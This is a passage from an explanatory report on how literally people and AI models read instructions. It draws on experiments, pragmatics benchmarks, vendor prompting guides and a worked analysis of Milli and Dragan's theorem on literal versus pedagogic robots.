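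The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, were early systems by current standards, and both chose 50. The students had greatly overestimated them, but this didn't hurt their results, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A player who chooses 0, for example, faces a target of about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Students therefore won prizes despite their false belief about the models, and they did not learn what the models had chosen until the end of the session.

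The students played all their games against people before the game against the models, so practice may explain part of the difference. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks from about 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of students choosing 0 still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with only 54 students this could be chance.

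People do not always adjust much to their opponents. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields. It found that participants changed their strategies only modestly when they faced different pools of opponents. Colonel Blotto has many more possible moves than the beauty contest, so even players who think a new opponent is cleverer may not know how to respond.

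### Will people fill in what an assistant leaves out?

People might fail to understand an AI's brief messages if they doubt that it is being cooperative. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this with 114 people who monitored four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as each drone's battery level and altitude. With help from a voice assistant, participants had to click a number when it became critical. Before each scene of about 17 seconds, a briefing warned them about either most of the coming problems or only a few.

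Half of the participants had an assistant that announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had a planning program based on the Rational Speech Act model. It tracked what the listener had been told in the briefing and could shorten the alert to "battery low" when it predicted that the listener would know which drone it meant. It used the time saved to mention other problems.

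People understood the short alerts well. Their first click was correct 92.7% of the time, compared with the 29.0% expected from choosing at random among everything the words could refer to. They reached the right number about half a second sooner than after a full alert, measured from when the voice began to speak. Measured from when it finished, they took about 0.6 seconds longer, which suggests that they needed time to work out the missing detail.

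Participants with the planning program caught 85.8% of the problems, against 78.5% for those with the other assistant. The benefit was concentrated in scenes where the briefing had covered few problems (86.0% against 74.5%). The program also chose which problems to mention and when, so the gain may not have come from the shorter alerts.

People's performance may have been less impressive than the 29% baseline makes it look. Someone who hears "battery low" can find which of the four battery levels has become critical without considering why the assistant left out the drone's number. But Das and colleagues found that people's prior expectations also mattered. Among the numbers an alert could refer to, those that people had expected to become critical had 58% higher odds of being clicked first, even after allowing for the value on the screen.

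This contrasts with people's reluctance to read ChatGPT's messages pragmatically. The drone participants did not rate the planning program as more competent or trustworthy than the other assistant, so unusually high regard for it cannot explain their success. Das and colleagues point instead to the setting, in which a fictional mission control gave the person and the assistant the same briefing and the two worked as partners. A similar change in presentation made speakers more considerate in Peña's experiment. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not prove that cooperation made the difference.

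One participant enjoyed working out what the partial alerts left out, while another felt that they slowed things down. The experiment set the assistant's model of what each listener knew to match the briefing, but an assistant in an office has to guess what its user knows. People who can complete an assistant's short messages also do not necessarily expect it to complete theirs.

### A missing measurement

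No published experiment appears to measure how many steps of reasoning users take about an AI's reading of their instructions. Recent work that applies level-k models to AI mostly asks how deeply the models themselves reason. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), for example, sets out hypotheses about how a model's size and settings affect how deeply it reasons. Das and colleagues cite a review of 51 studies of pragmatics in human-computer interaction, which also found that most of the research tested machines and little of it examined what people infer.

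The beauty contest against ChatGPT and Claude is the closest evidence, but it concerns beliefs about an AI as an opponent rather than as a reader of instructions. The average choice fell from 29 to 23. This does not show that a typical student went from roughly one step of reasoning to two, although those steps lead to 33 and 22. A few students changed their approach completely, and the rest moved much less. Without the choices of 0, the averages are 30.5 and 27.2.

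The studies of instructions cannot establish how many steps of reasoning users take either. Writing a detailed specification for an AI that is expected to follow it literally is consistent with one step. A brief request is consistent with anything from zero to three steps, and may only mean that the user expects to correct the first attempt.

Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by making an AI the listener in a reference game. In the complex rounds, two messages work equally well for a literal listener, so a speaker has reason to prefer one only if they trust the listener to reason. If people sent that message more often to an AI they believed was pragmatic, they would be relying on it to reason about their choice of words. Speakers with human partners chose each message about equally often, so a test with an AI might find the same. That result wouldn't show whether people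 doubted the AI's reasoning or hadn't considered it.

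## How literally do current assistants read instructions?

The same assistant can read instructions literally in one situation and pragmatically in another, so a user who expects a literal reading may be right or wrong. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the strongest models usually pick the intended meaning when asked to identify it, but how they act on an instruction depends on the model and on developer instructions that the user never sees.

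### Choosing the intended meaning

*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 943 multiple-choice questions in English and 943 in Chinese. The questions cover irony, jokes, indirect requests and other cases where a speaker means something beyond the words. Researchers wrote some scenarios for testing, and others come from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*, a Chinese series.

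The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaged about 93% in both languages. The weakest, a small Llama model, averaged 51% in English and 36% in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the comedy questions. Gemini beat their average in five of the six comparisons, but most other models scored below it.

When the models were wrong, they usually chose the literal option. Literal answers were the largest group of errors in 31 of the 32 sets of results that Cao and colleagues analysed. In the purpose-written scenarios, they made up 79% of errors in English and 66% in Chinese. Literal errors made up a smaller share of people's mistakes. The gap was widest for irony in the Chinese comedy, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, against 15% of people's.

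These are shares of errors, not of all answers. The questions about indirect requests are the closest to instructions, and Gemini answered 97% of them correctly in English and all of them in Chinese. The shares also depend on which wrong options the questions included. For example, the comedy questions about irony had no option for a reader who sensed a hidden meaning but guessed the wrong one.

How literally a model reads can also depend on the user's language. The four models from Chinese developers averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. The other four fell from 66% in English to 56% in Chinese.

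Cao and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step slightly raised the share of its errors that were literal readings, and asking it to consider what the speaker was thinking lowered that share. But the models sometimes replaced a literal answer with a different wrong one. The researchers switched off the models' built-in thinking or kept it to a minimum, so these results do not show what happens when a model thinks at length by itself.

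### What thinking does to "some" and "or"

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can often control how much. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only the amount of reasoning and recorded how each model's reading changed. In a typical question, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" is the literal one. Neither is a mistake, because "Some boys play" is still logically true if all the boys play.

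Of 40 open models, whose weights anyone can download, 30 read "some", "or" or both more literally with thinking on. Four became less literal, one shifted in only one answer format, and five showed no clear change. The table gives the change in the share of pragmatic answers for several models. For gpt-oss, GPT-5 and Claude, which have no simple on-off comparison in the study, the table compares the most thinking with the least.

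| Model | "Some" (not all) | "Or" (not both) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28 points | −36 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −51 points | −47 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | −31 points | −25 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −17 points (could be chance) | −22 points |
| GPT-5 | −21 points | −19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21 points | +11 points (could be chance) |

DeepSeek-V4 was another exception. Thinking raised its rate of pragmatic readings of "some" by 9 points in the Pro version and 17 in the Flash version. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the question format. Thinking made it more literal when the question offered three answers instead of yes or no.

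Kou and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at different points and forced an answer, to find out where the reading changes. On a larger set of questions about "some", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and 1% after its full reasoning. In two-thirds of its reasoning traces, the answer went from pragmatic early on to literal at the end. So the model can draw the inference, but then drops it. Kou and colleagues suggest that it spends the rest of its reasoning on what the sentence strictly entails.

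Thinking had the opposite effect when meaning depends on context. For example, answering "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no without stating it. On one set of such indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. It also helped with figurative language and unstated assumptions.

An assistant that thinks longer might therefore get better at seeing why the user mentioned an audit, but worse at handling "you can delete some of the drafts". The user expects a few drafts to remain, but "some" in its strictly logical sense allows the assistant to delete them all. This is an extrapolation, because the models in the study answered questions and did not carry out instructions.

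The tendency also depends on training. An early version of the open model OLMo 3 read "some" pragmatically 76% of the time without thinking, but that fell to 40% after training on examples of written-out reasoning. In Tülu 3, the drop came during training on preferences between answers. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on another model's reasoning, pragmatic readings instead rose from 41% to 86%. Users therefore can't predict how literal a model will be just from knowing that it is newer or that it reasons.

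### Understanding a sentence and acting on an instruction

A test question about implied meaning makes it clear that there is something to infer, lists the possible answers and supplies the relevant facts. For the folder request, the question might be why the user mentioned an audit, with "auditors will need the records" among the options. Picking that option doesn't show that the model would keep the invoices. When it gets the real request, it has a list of files but no question about the audit. It has to notice that the request leaves something open, find out what the auditors need, and decide how far it may go without asking.

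Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, found a similar gap between judging a response and producing one. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three kinds of task, but tested only three models on the task most relevant here. That task uses questions that rest on a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that France has no king. Most of the models were much better at judging whether an answer had challenged the assumption than at challenging it themselves.

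Across the three tasks, a correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct response to the same item. Instructions can rest on false assumptions too. For example, a user might ask an assistant to delete "the duplicates" when two of the files differ by one signature. The assistant may be able to say, when asked, that those two files aren't duplicates, and still delete one of them.

In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), models played a game in which one player gives a clue to a point on a scale and the other guesses the point. "Early winter", for example, was a clue for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100). The best models guessed about as accurately as people and also produced good clues. Adding a calculation based on the Rational Speech Act model improved the clues but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the guesses.

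People's guesses varied more than the models', even where the averages were close. So when an instruction is ambiguous, an assistant may identify the most common meaning and still underestimate how many users mean something else.

A model can also act well without understanding the hint. An assistant that never deletes files without permission will keep the invoices, whether or not it has worked out why the audit matters. An assistant that does understand the user may still hold back because its developer told it to. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers who use its Claude models, when a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even if the user wanted it to make them.

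Anthropic offers developers two opposite instructions for such cases. One tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action and carry it out, and the other tells it to give information and recommendations unless the user clearly asks for changes. Developers put text like this in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with the user's message. Two products built on the same model can therefore treat the same request differently, and the user may have no way of knowing which instruction a product uses.

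### When speakers know different things

In multiple-choice tests, the speaker's words are usually reliable and the listener has the facts. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested models in a harder situation, with no human participants. Three models acted as directors and a fourth as the builder, and none of them saw the whole plan for a structure made of large toy blocks. Each director saw one side and described it to the builder, which could place or remove one block per turn.

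The builder was GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, and it could use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure. The researchers told it to take each message at face value, told it to consider how well the message followed Grice's maxims, or gave it no advice about interpretation. The table shows how much of the structure the team added in 20 turns, averaged over 40 games.

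| Advice to the builder | Directors: GPT-4.1-mini | Directors: GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Read literally | 6.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Read pragmatically | 8.7 points | 8.4 points |

With GPT-4.1-mini directors, advising the builder to read instructions pragmatically helped, but advising it to read them literally made no clear difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the builder was already reading fairly literally. With the newer directors, neither kind of advice made a clear difference, perhaps because their instructions already worked for a literal reader. The one improvement was barely statistically significant, so this is weak evidence about how the builder usually reads.

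The tool mattered more than the advice to read pragmatically. Without the tool, teams with GPT-4.1-mini directors made almost no progress, and the advice no longer helped. But the tool could estimate progress towards the finished structure, and an assistant tidying a folder has no tool that can measure how close it is to what the user wants.

In the experiments, inaccurate descriptions did the most damage, followed by irrelevant instructions (such as a request to change a wall that was already complete) and then long messages. Giving two instructions at once hardly mattered. A more capable builder could often find a permitted move in an inaccurate instruction, but not necessarily the one that matched what the director could see, so its errors can be harder to notice.

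GPT-4.1-mini made more failed moves as the messages grew longer, while GPT-5.4-mini was steadier. The professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study wrote about twice as much for an AI as for a colleague. Writing more is a reasonable precaution with a model that reads instructions literally, but the extra length may itself cause errors if the model is weak.

### Anthropic's advice on successive models

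Laboratory tests cover few of the models people use at any one time. Prompting guides are another source of evidence, because AI companies use them to warn customers when a new model responds differently to the same words. The guides contain few measurements and mostly concern people who build software. Anthropic's guides describe several such changes in little more than a year.

| Claude models | Anthropic's description |
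|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Follow instructions more precisely than earlier models |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Tend to add files and features that nobody requested |
| Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6 and needs less direction |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | "Literal instruction following" is one of the points to consider when writing prompts |
| Opus 5 and Fable 5 (July 2026) | Need fewer rules and can rely more on judgement |

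Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned that customers who liked earlier models' habit of going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for it. The current guide repeats this advice for all current models. In one example, "create an analytics dashboard" becomes a request for as many relevant features as possible.

Descriptions of Opus 4.7 seem to conflict. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as better at handling ambiguous tasks. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a second-hand summary of Anthropic's advice, describes it as following wording more literally than its predecessor, especially at lower effort settings. In gu-log's example, if a prompt tells Opus 4.7 to find all the problems in some code but report only the serious ones, the model may report fewer of the actual problems.

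Both descriptions can be true, because a model can be good at filling gaps in an instruction and still take what the user did write strictly. In the folder example, such an assistant might work out without being told that auditors need invoices. But if the user had written "keep only this year's files", it might delete last year's invoices, which a less literal assistant would have kept.

Prompting habits that worked with one model can therefore cause problems with the next. Developers learned to write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" when models used a tool too rarely. Anthropic now advises ordinary wording, because the emphasis may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often. Telling a model to check its work catches errors with most Claude models, but can make Opus 5 check too much.

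Anthropic's own engineers had kept old habits too. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that they removed more than 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, their coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable drop in its scores on their coding tests. The old prompt included an instruction to write no comments in code by default, which was wrong for users who wanted them. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

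The engineers also found that the system prompt, saved instructions and user's message sometimes contradicted one another. For example, a request might include instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and to add no comments. They report that Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think harder.

Users who don't read these guides have to learn about each change from how the assistant behaves. For example, if a model fills in missing details, a user may learn that "clean up the folder" is enough, but an updated model may interpret the same words more literally. A user who learned to write emphatic lists of rules for a literal model may find that a newer one applies them more widely than intended.

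Developers cannot turn off thinking on the latest models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although the models may skip it for easy requests. Kou and colleagues' mixed results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 do not show whether having thinking always available makes these newer models more literal about words like "some".

### How much reasoning do models expect from people?

A pragmatic reader can go wrong by expecting too much of the speaker. Experiments with the beauty contest game suggest that some models overestimate how far people reason.

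Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, repeated classic versions of the game with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described the opponents to each model and compared its choices with those of people in the original experiments. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models chose numbers close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher ones against first-year students.

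Except for a small Llama model, the models still generally chose lower numbers than people had. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* summarises the result as a guess of about 18 for the models and about 37 for people. In a two-thirds game with that human average, any guess from 19 to 31 would beat 18, so a model can lose by reasoning too many steps ahead.

A low number does not prove that the model reasoned well. With only two players, the lower number always wins, because two-thirds of the average is closer to it, so choosing 0 can never lose. None of the models consistently chose 0. People are not much better. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of conference audiences chose 0. The beauty contest is also famous, so a model may have learned from its training data that clever players choose low numbers.

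Other games give mixed results. Kader and Lee (2024), cited in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and found that models trained to reason took about three steps, compared with fewer than two for people. But in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, simulated players in a beauty contest took at most about one step, fewer than people. A study of the 11–20 game, cited by Alekseenko and colleagues, also found that models reasoned less deeply than people.

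*Not Yet*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that models played too simply in Colonel Blotto tournaments, where players divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. People took all of the top ten places in both tournaments that included models, even when models submitted as many strategies as people did. The best human strategies concentrated on a few states without abandoning the rest, while the models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped plans. Overestimating people is therefore not a general trait of models. The beauty contest results also come from models that are now old.

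No study in this group tested whether a model that overestimates people in a game also reads too much into their instructions, but the reference games suggest what that error would look like. A listener who assumes that speakers always choose the best message will be certain that "red" means the red square, because a speaker who meant the red circle would have chosen a clearer message. Degen and Franke's speakers, however, chose the clearer message in such cases only 82% to 95% of the time, so the listener should be about 85% to 95% sure. The square is still the best guess, but an assistant that is certain of it has no reason to check before deleting the circle.

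## Which wrong assumption about the user costs more?

An assistant can read too much into a user's wording or too little. If a user mentions an audit, the assistant may take it as a deliberate hint when the user only wanted to give a date, or as a date when the user was relying on the hint. Milli and Dragan compared these two mistakes for robots that learn what people want by watching them act. They proved that a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching it never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not. The theorem only partly supports the conclusion that assistants should read less into their instructions.

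### A game with a shared payoff

The theorem applies to any game in which both players receive the same payoff. Milli and Dragan use a game from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which a human and a robot work towards a goal that only the human knows. Both therefore have a reason to help the robot work out the goal. The payoff can be the points the pair go on to earn, or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal.

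The players are the literal human and robot (H0 and R0) and the pedagogic human and robot (H1 and R1) from Milli and Dragan's chain of reasoning. The proof relies on how each player responds to the previous one. R0 makes the best reply to H0, who isn't trying to teach. H1 tries to teach R0, and does at least as well with R0 as H0 would. R1, which other researchers call pragmatic, makes the best reply to H1.

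Given the folder request, an assistant built like R0 would consider what people who type that request usually want, rather than just carry it out word for word. If it knew that auditors need records, it might well keep the invoices. But it wouldn't consider why the user wrote "Friday's audit" when "by Thursday night" was available. The assistant that deleted the invoices was following a different policy, which does not appear in the theorem.

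### The proof

Write U(H, R) for the payoff when human H plays with robot R. Milli and Dragan's ranking is:

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one line for each sign:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the best reply to H1.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the best reply to H0.

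The robot is wrong about the human in the second and fourth pairs, and the second never does worse than the fourth. The proof allows the human to be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach R0 doesn't backfire, but it requires the robot to respond perfectly to the human it assumes.

Milli and Dragan write that the fourth pair "always" does worse than the second, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats this. But the proof also allows a tie.

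### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the four players with a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed, the literal human is equally likely to take either route, while the pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

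Suppose both robots initially assign equal probability to "allowed" and "forbidden". If the person walks on the grass, both infer that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, R0 assumes that everyone would do so if the grass were forbidden but only half would if it were allowed, so it assigns "forbidden" a probability of 2/3. R1 assigns it a probability of 1, because it assumes the person is teaching and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed.

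We measure each mistake by the square of the gap between 1 and the probability the robot assigns to the truth. A robot that assigns a probability of 2/3 to the truth has a loss of 1/9. Under this rule, a robot minimizes its expected loss by reporting its honest probability.

| Human and robot | Loss if grass is allowed | Loss if grass is forbidden | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pedagogic robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
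| Pedagogic human, literal robot | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Literal human, literal robot | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Literal human, pedagogic robot | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The worst pair scores so badly because R1 rules out the truth whenever a literal human happens to take the pavement across from good grass. R0's mistake with a teacher is milder, since it reaches the right answer with too little confidence. The gap also depends on how we score the robots. If they only had to name the likelier answer, both would say "forbidden" after seeing the pavement, and they would tie whichever human they were paired with.

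### One robot for many people

The losses of 1/18 and 1/4 involve different humans as well as different robots, so part of the gap exists because people who teach are easier to learn from, and a designer cannot choose the people. To measure the effect of the robot's mistake alone, we have to hold the human fixed. Treating a teacher as literal then raises the loss by 1/18, from 0, while treating a literal person as a teacher raises it by 1/12, from 1/6 to 1/4.

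A robot that meets both kinds of people must therefore weight the two losses by how common each kind is. If a share p of people teach, R0 loses p/18 + (1 − p)/6 on average, and R1 loses (1 − p)/4. The two averages are equal when p is 60%. Above that, the pedagogic reading (R1) loses less on average, even though wrongly assuming that a person teaches is still the bigger mistake in any single case.

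The threshold is different in other games. If the payoffs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, in the order of the ranking, misreading a teacher reduces the payoff by 8 and misreading a literal person reduces it by 1, so R1 is better if more than one person in nine teaches. The theorem doesn't limit the relative size of these two losses, so a designer can't use it to determine which reading is better on average.

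R0 gets at least U(H0, R0) with either human, while R1 can get as little as U(H0, R1), which is no higher. R0's worst case is therefore at least as good as R1's, so a designer who knows nothing about the users and mainly wants to limit the damage has a reason to choose R0.

A robot given the share of teachers, p, can do better than R0 or R1. After seeing someone take the pavement, it should give "forbidden" a probability of 2/(3 − p). When 60% of people teach, that probability is 83%, and the robot loses 1/12 on average, compared with 1/10 for R0 and R1.

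The theorem also doesn't cover the user whose invoices get deleted. In the second pair, the pedagogic human writes for a literal robot and gets one. Only the robot's assumption about the human is wrong, which helps explain why that pair does well. A user who omits "keep the invoices" because they are sure the assistant will work it out is writing for R1, one level higher. If that user gets R0, the two are too many levels apart for the ranking to apply, and the result can be worse than for any of the four pairs.

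### When people try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Its 60 participants steered through small grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some only had to earn points. The rest also learned that another person would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

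People who were only earning points took efficient routes. Those who were showing the rules made detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Even a standard algorithm not designed to account for teaching learned the rules better from these routes. This result supports the second line of the proof.

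Milli and Dragan then had both robots guess the rules from people's routes. As the theorem predicts, R0 did better with people who were showing than R1 did with people who weren't. But R0 also did slightly better than R1 with the people who were showing. That difference could be chance, but according to the first line of the proof, R1 should do at least as well there. On these data, the literal robot was at least as good a choice with either group.

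The proof is sound, but R1 was a best response to a model of how people teach, and real people departed from that model. When Milli and Dragan simulated people who followed it exactly, R1 did better with teachers, as expected.

People who were supposed to teach did not always do so. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. In a simulation where 70% of people taught, R1's accuracy fell to 90% and R0's hardly changed. In another simulation, where people switched between teaching and not teaching from one move to the next, R1's accuracy was 97% if everyone taught on half their moves, but 90% if the proportion varied between people as it did in the data.

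However, R1 still beat R0 in these simulations, so the mixture of people cannot fully explain why R1 did no better with real people. People must also have taught in ways that neither model captures, and this hurt R1 more than R0. Milli and Dragan consider this the stronger reason to prefer R0. Their evidence comes from one small experiment with one kind of task, and the surprising difference was not statistically significant. It shows that R1 can be fragile, but not that R0 is generally better with people who teach.

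### Better predictions, worse guesses

Milli and Dragan found that giving R1 a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses. They used the model that mixes teaching with not teaching, which predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone. They point out that a model can be better at predicting what people will do but worse at inferring what they want.

A small example proves this. Suppose there are two goals, A and B, and three actions, x, y and z. A robot has records of nine people. Of the three with goal A, two did x and one did y. Of the six with goal B, two did y and four did z. The tables show how likely each action is under two models of these people.

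| Model 1 | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

| Model 2 | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly. It gives the nine actions a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times model 2's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

Now suppose the robot uses each model to infer the goals, and assumes at the start that A and B are equally likely. Both models are certain and correct about x and z. For someone who did y, model 1 gives each goal 50%, while model 2 gives A one-third and B two-thirds. Of the three people who did y, one had goal A and two had goal B, so model 2 comes closer. The probabilities it gives to their true goals multiply to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.148. The figure for model 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 for model 2, which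 would reverse the result.)

The example depends on the robot starting with a wrong assumption about how common each goal is. Goal B was twice as common as goal A, and if the robot knew that, model 1 would reach 0.148 and model 2 would drop to 0.128. A perfect model of people, which would include how common each goal is, would therefore also be the best model for inferring their goals. But real models are imperfect, and an imperfect model can become more accurate at predicting behavior by capturing details unrelated to the goal. A model of users might predict the length of their messages very well and still be wrong about what they mean by leaving out the invoices.

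Later work is mixed on how much such errors matter. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small error in a robot's model of a person can, in the worst case, make its estimate of the person's goal arbitrarily wrong. They also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the estimate grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes foresight would conclude that the person did not much prefer the distant one.

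### The case for pragmatic robots

The strongest results for pragmatic robots come from simulations in which the human behaves as the robot expects. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person and a robot cooking together, where only the person knows the recipe. In one case the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added it, and switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same actions and fails to work out the recipe.

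The table shows how often the pair cooked the right dish with four possible recipes. The first three rows differ in how reliably the simulated person chose good actions.

| Simulated person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic | 24% | 29% |
| Fairly reliable | 38% | 70% |
| Reliable | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

Each column pairs the robot with the person it expects, so the table doesn't show what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. It does show how much a pair can gain when the human teaches and the robot expects it, though the gain is small if the person is erratic. When this gain is larger, a designer can accept a robot that misreads more users.

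In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply directly to Milli and Dragan. In their example, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot raises its estimate to 33%, because half of the people who wanted the second shape would have done the same. It still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top, which spoils the first shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been convinced that they wanted the second shape, so no move gets the person what they want. The same problem arises whenever the robot's initial estimate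 for the first shape is below one-third.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So it takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac argue that this reasoning makes robots more responsive to people, even when the robots' model of people is inaccurate, and so gives people more control over the outcome.

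But a robot that is easier to steer can still be wrong more often. Suppose that 20% of people want the first shape, 40% want the second shape and start at the side, and nobody considers what the robot will infer. The literal robot fails the first group, and the pragmatic robot fails the second. If everyone teaches, the literal robot still fails 20% of people and the pragmatic robot fails nobody. With these numbers, the two do equally well when half of the people teach. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so their results do not show how many people would teach.

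People do seem to benefit from reading demonstrations pragmatically. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), people learned from earlier participants' demonstrations and were told either that the demonstrators had meant to communicate or that they had not. They learned more when the demonstrator had been showing the task, and also when they believed that the demonstrator had. R1's trouble with the same kind of data may therefore come from its model of how people teach, not from its assumption that they teach.

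*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) uses "pragmatic" for a different kind of learner than R1. It paired artificial teachers with artificial learners, and the pragmatic learners beat literal ones even when the teacher was not trying to teach. These pragmatic learners had trained to act in ways that reveal their own goals. They were not making a best reply to a teacher, so their success does not contradict the theorem.

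### Mismatched speakers and listeners

The simulations by Naszádi and colleagues use messages instead of actions. A speaker describes one of five pictures by its colour, its shape or both, and a listener that has learned the words' meanings imperfectly tries to pick it out. There are two speakers, one writing for a literal listener and the other for a pragmatic one. The table shows how often the listener chose the right picture.

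| | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker expects a literal listener | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Speaker expects a pragmatic listener | 80.5% | 81.2% |

Accuracy depended much more on how the speaker wrote than on how the listener read. Speakers who expected a literal listener used 1.24 words on average, compared with 1.09 for the others, and the extra detail raised accuracy by four to five points. Even the pragmatic listener benefited, because a second word helped when it was unsure of the first. Pragmatic reading recovered only 0.7 points of the accuracy lost to shorter messages.

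Reasoning about the speaker mattered more when listeners had to learn the words first. Listeners that reasoned pragmatically during both learning and testing scored about four points higher than literal listeners, whichever speaker they had learned from.

In the top right cell of the table, the pragmatic listener assumes a speaker who writes for a literal listener, and it is paired with exactly that speaker. The cell therefore doesn't show whether reading too much into a message does harm. No speaker in the simulation ignored the listener or chose words carelessly, so the simulation has no counterpart to the worst pair in Milli and Dragan's ranking, a human who isn't teaching and a robot that thinks they are.

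### From actions to instructions

Teaching by action and teaching by language rely on similar reasoning. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2021) describes a communicative demonstration as an ordinary act with a message added to it, and draws on language to explain how it works. Someone who takes the pavement when they could have walked on the grass suggests that the grass is forbidden. Similarly, "red" suggests the red square because a speaker who meant the red circle could have said "circle".

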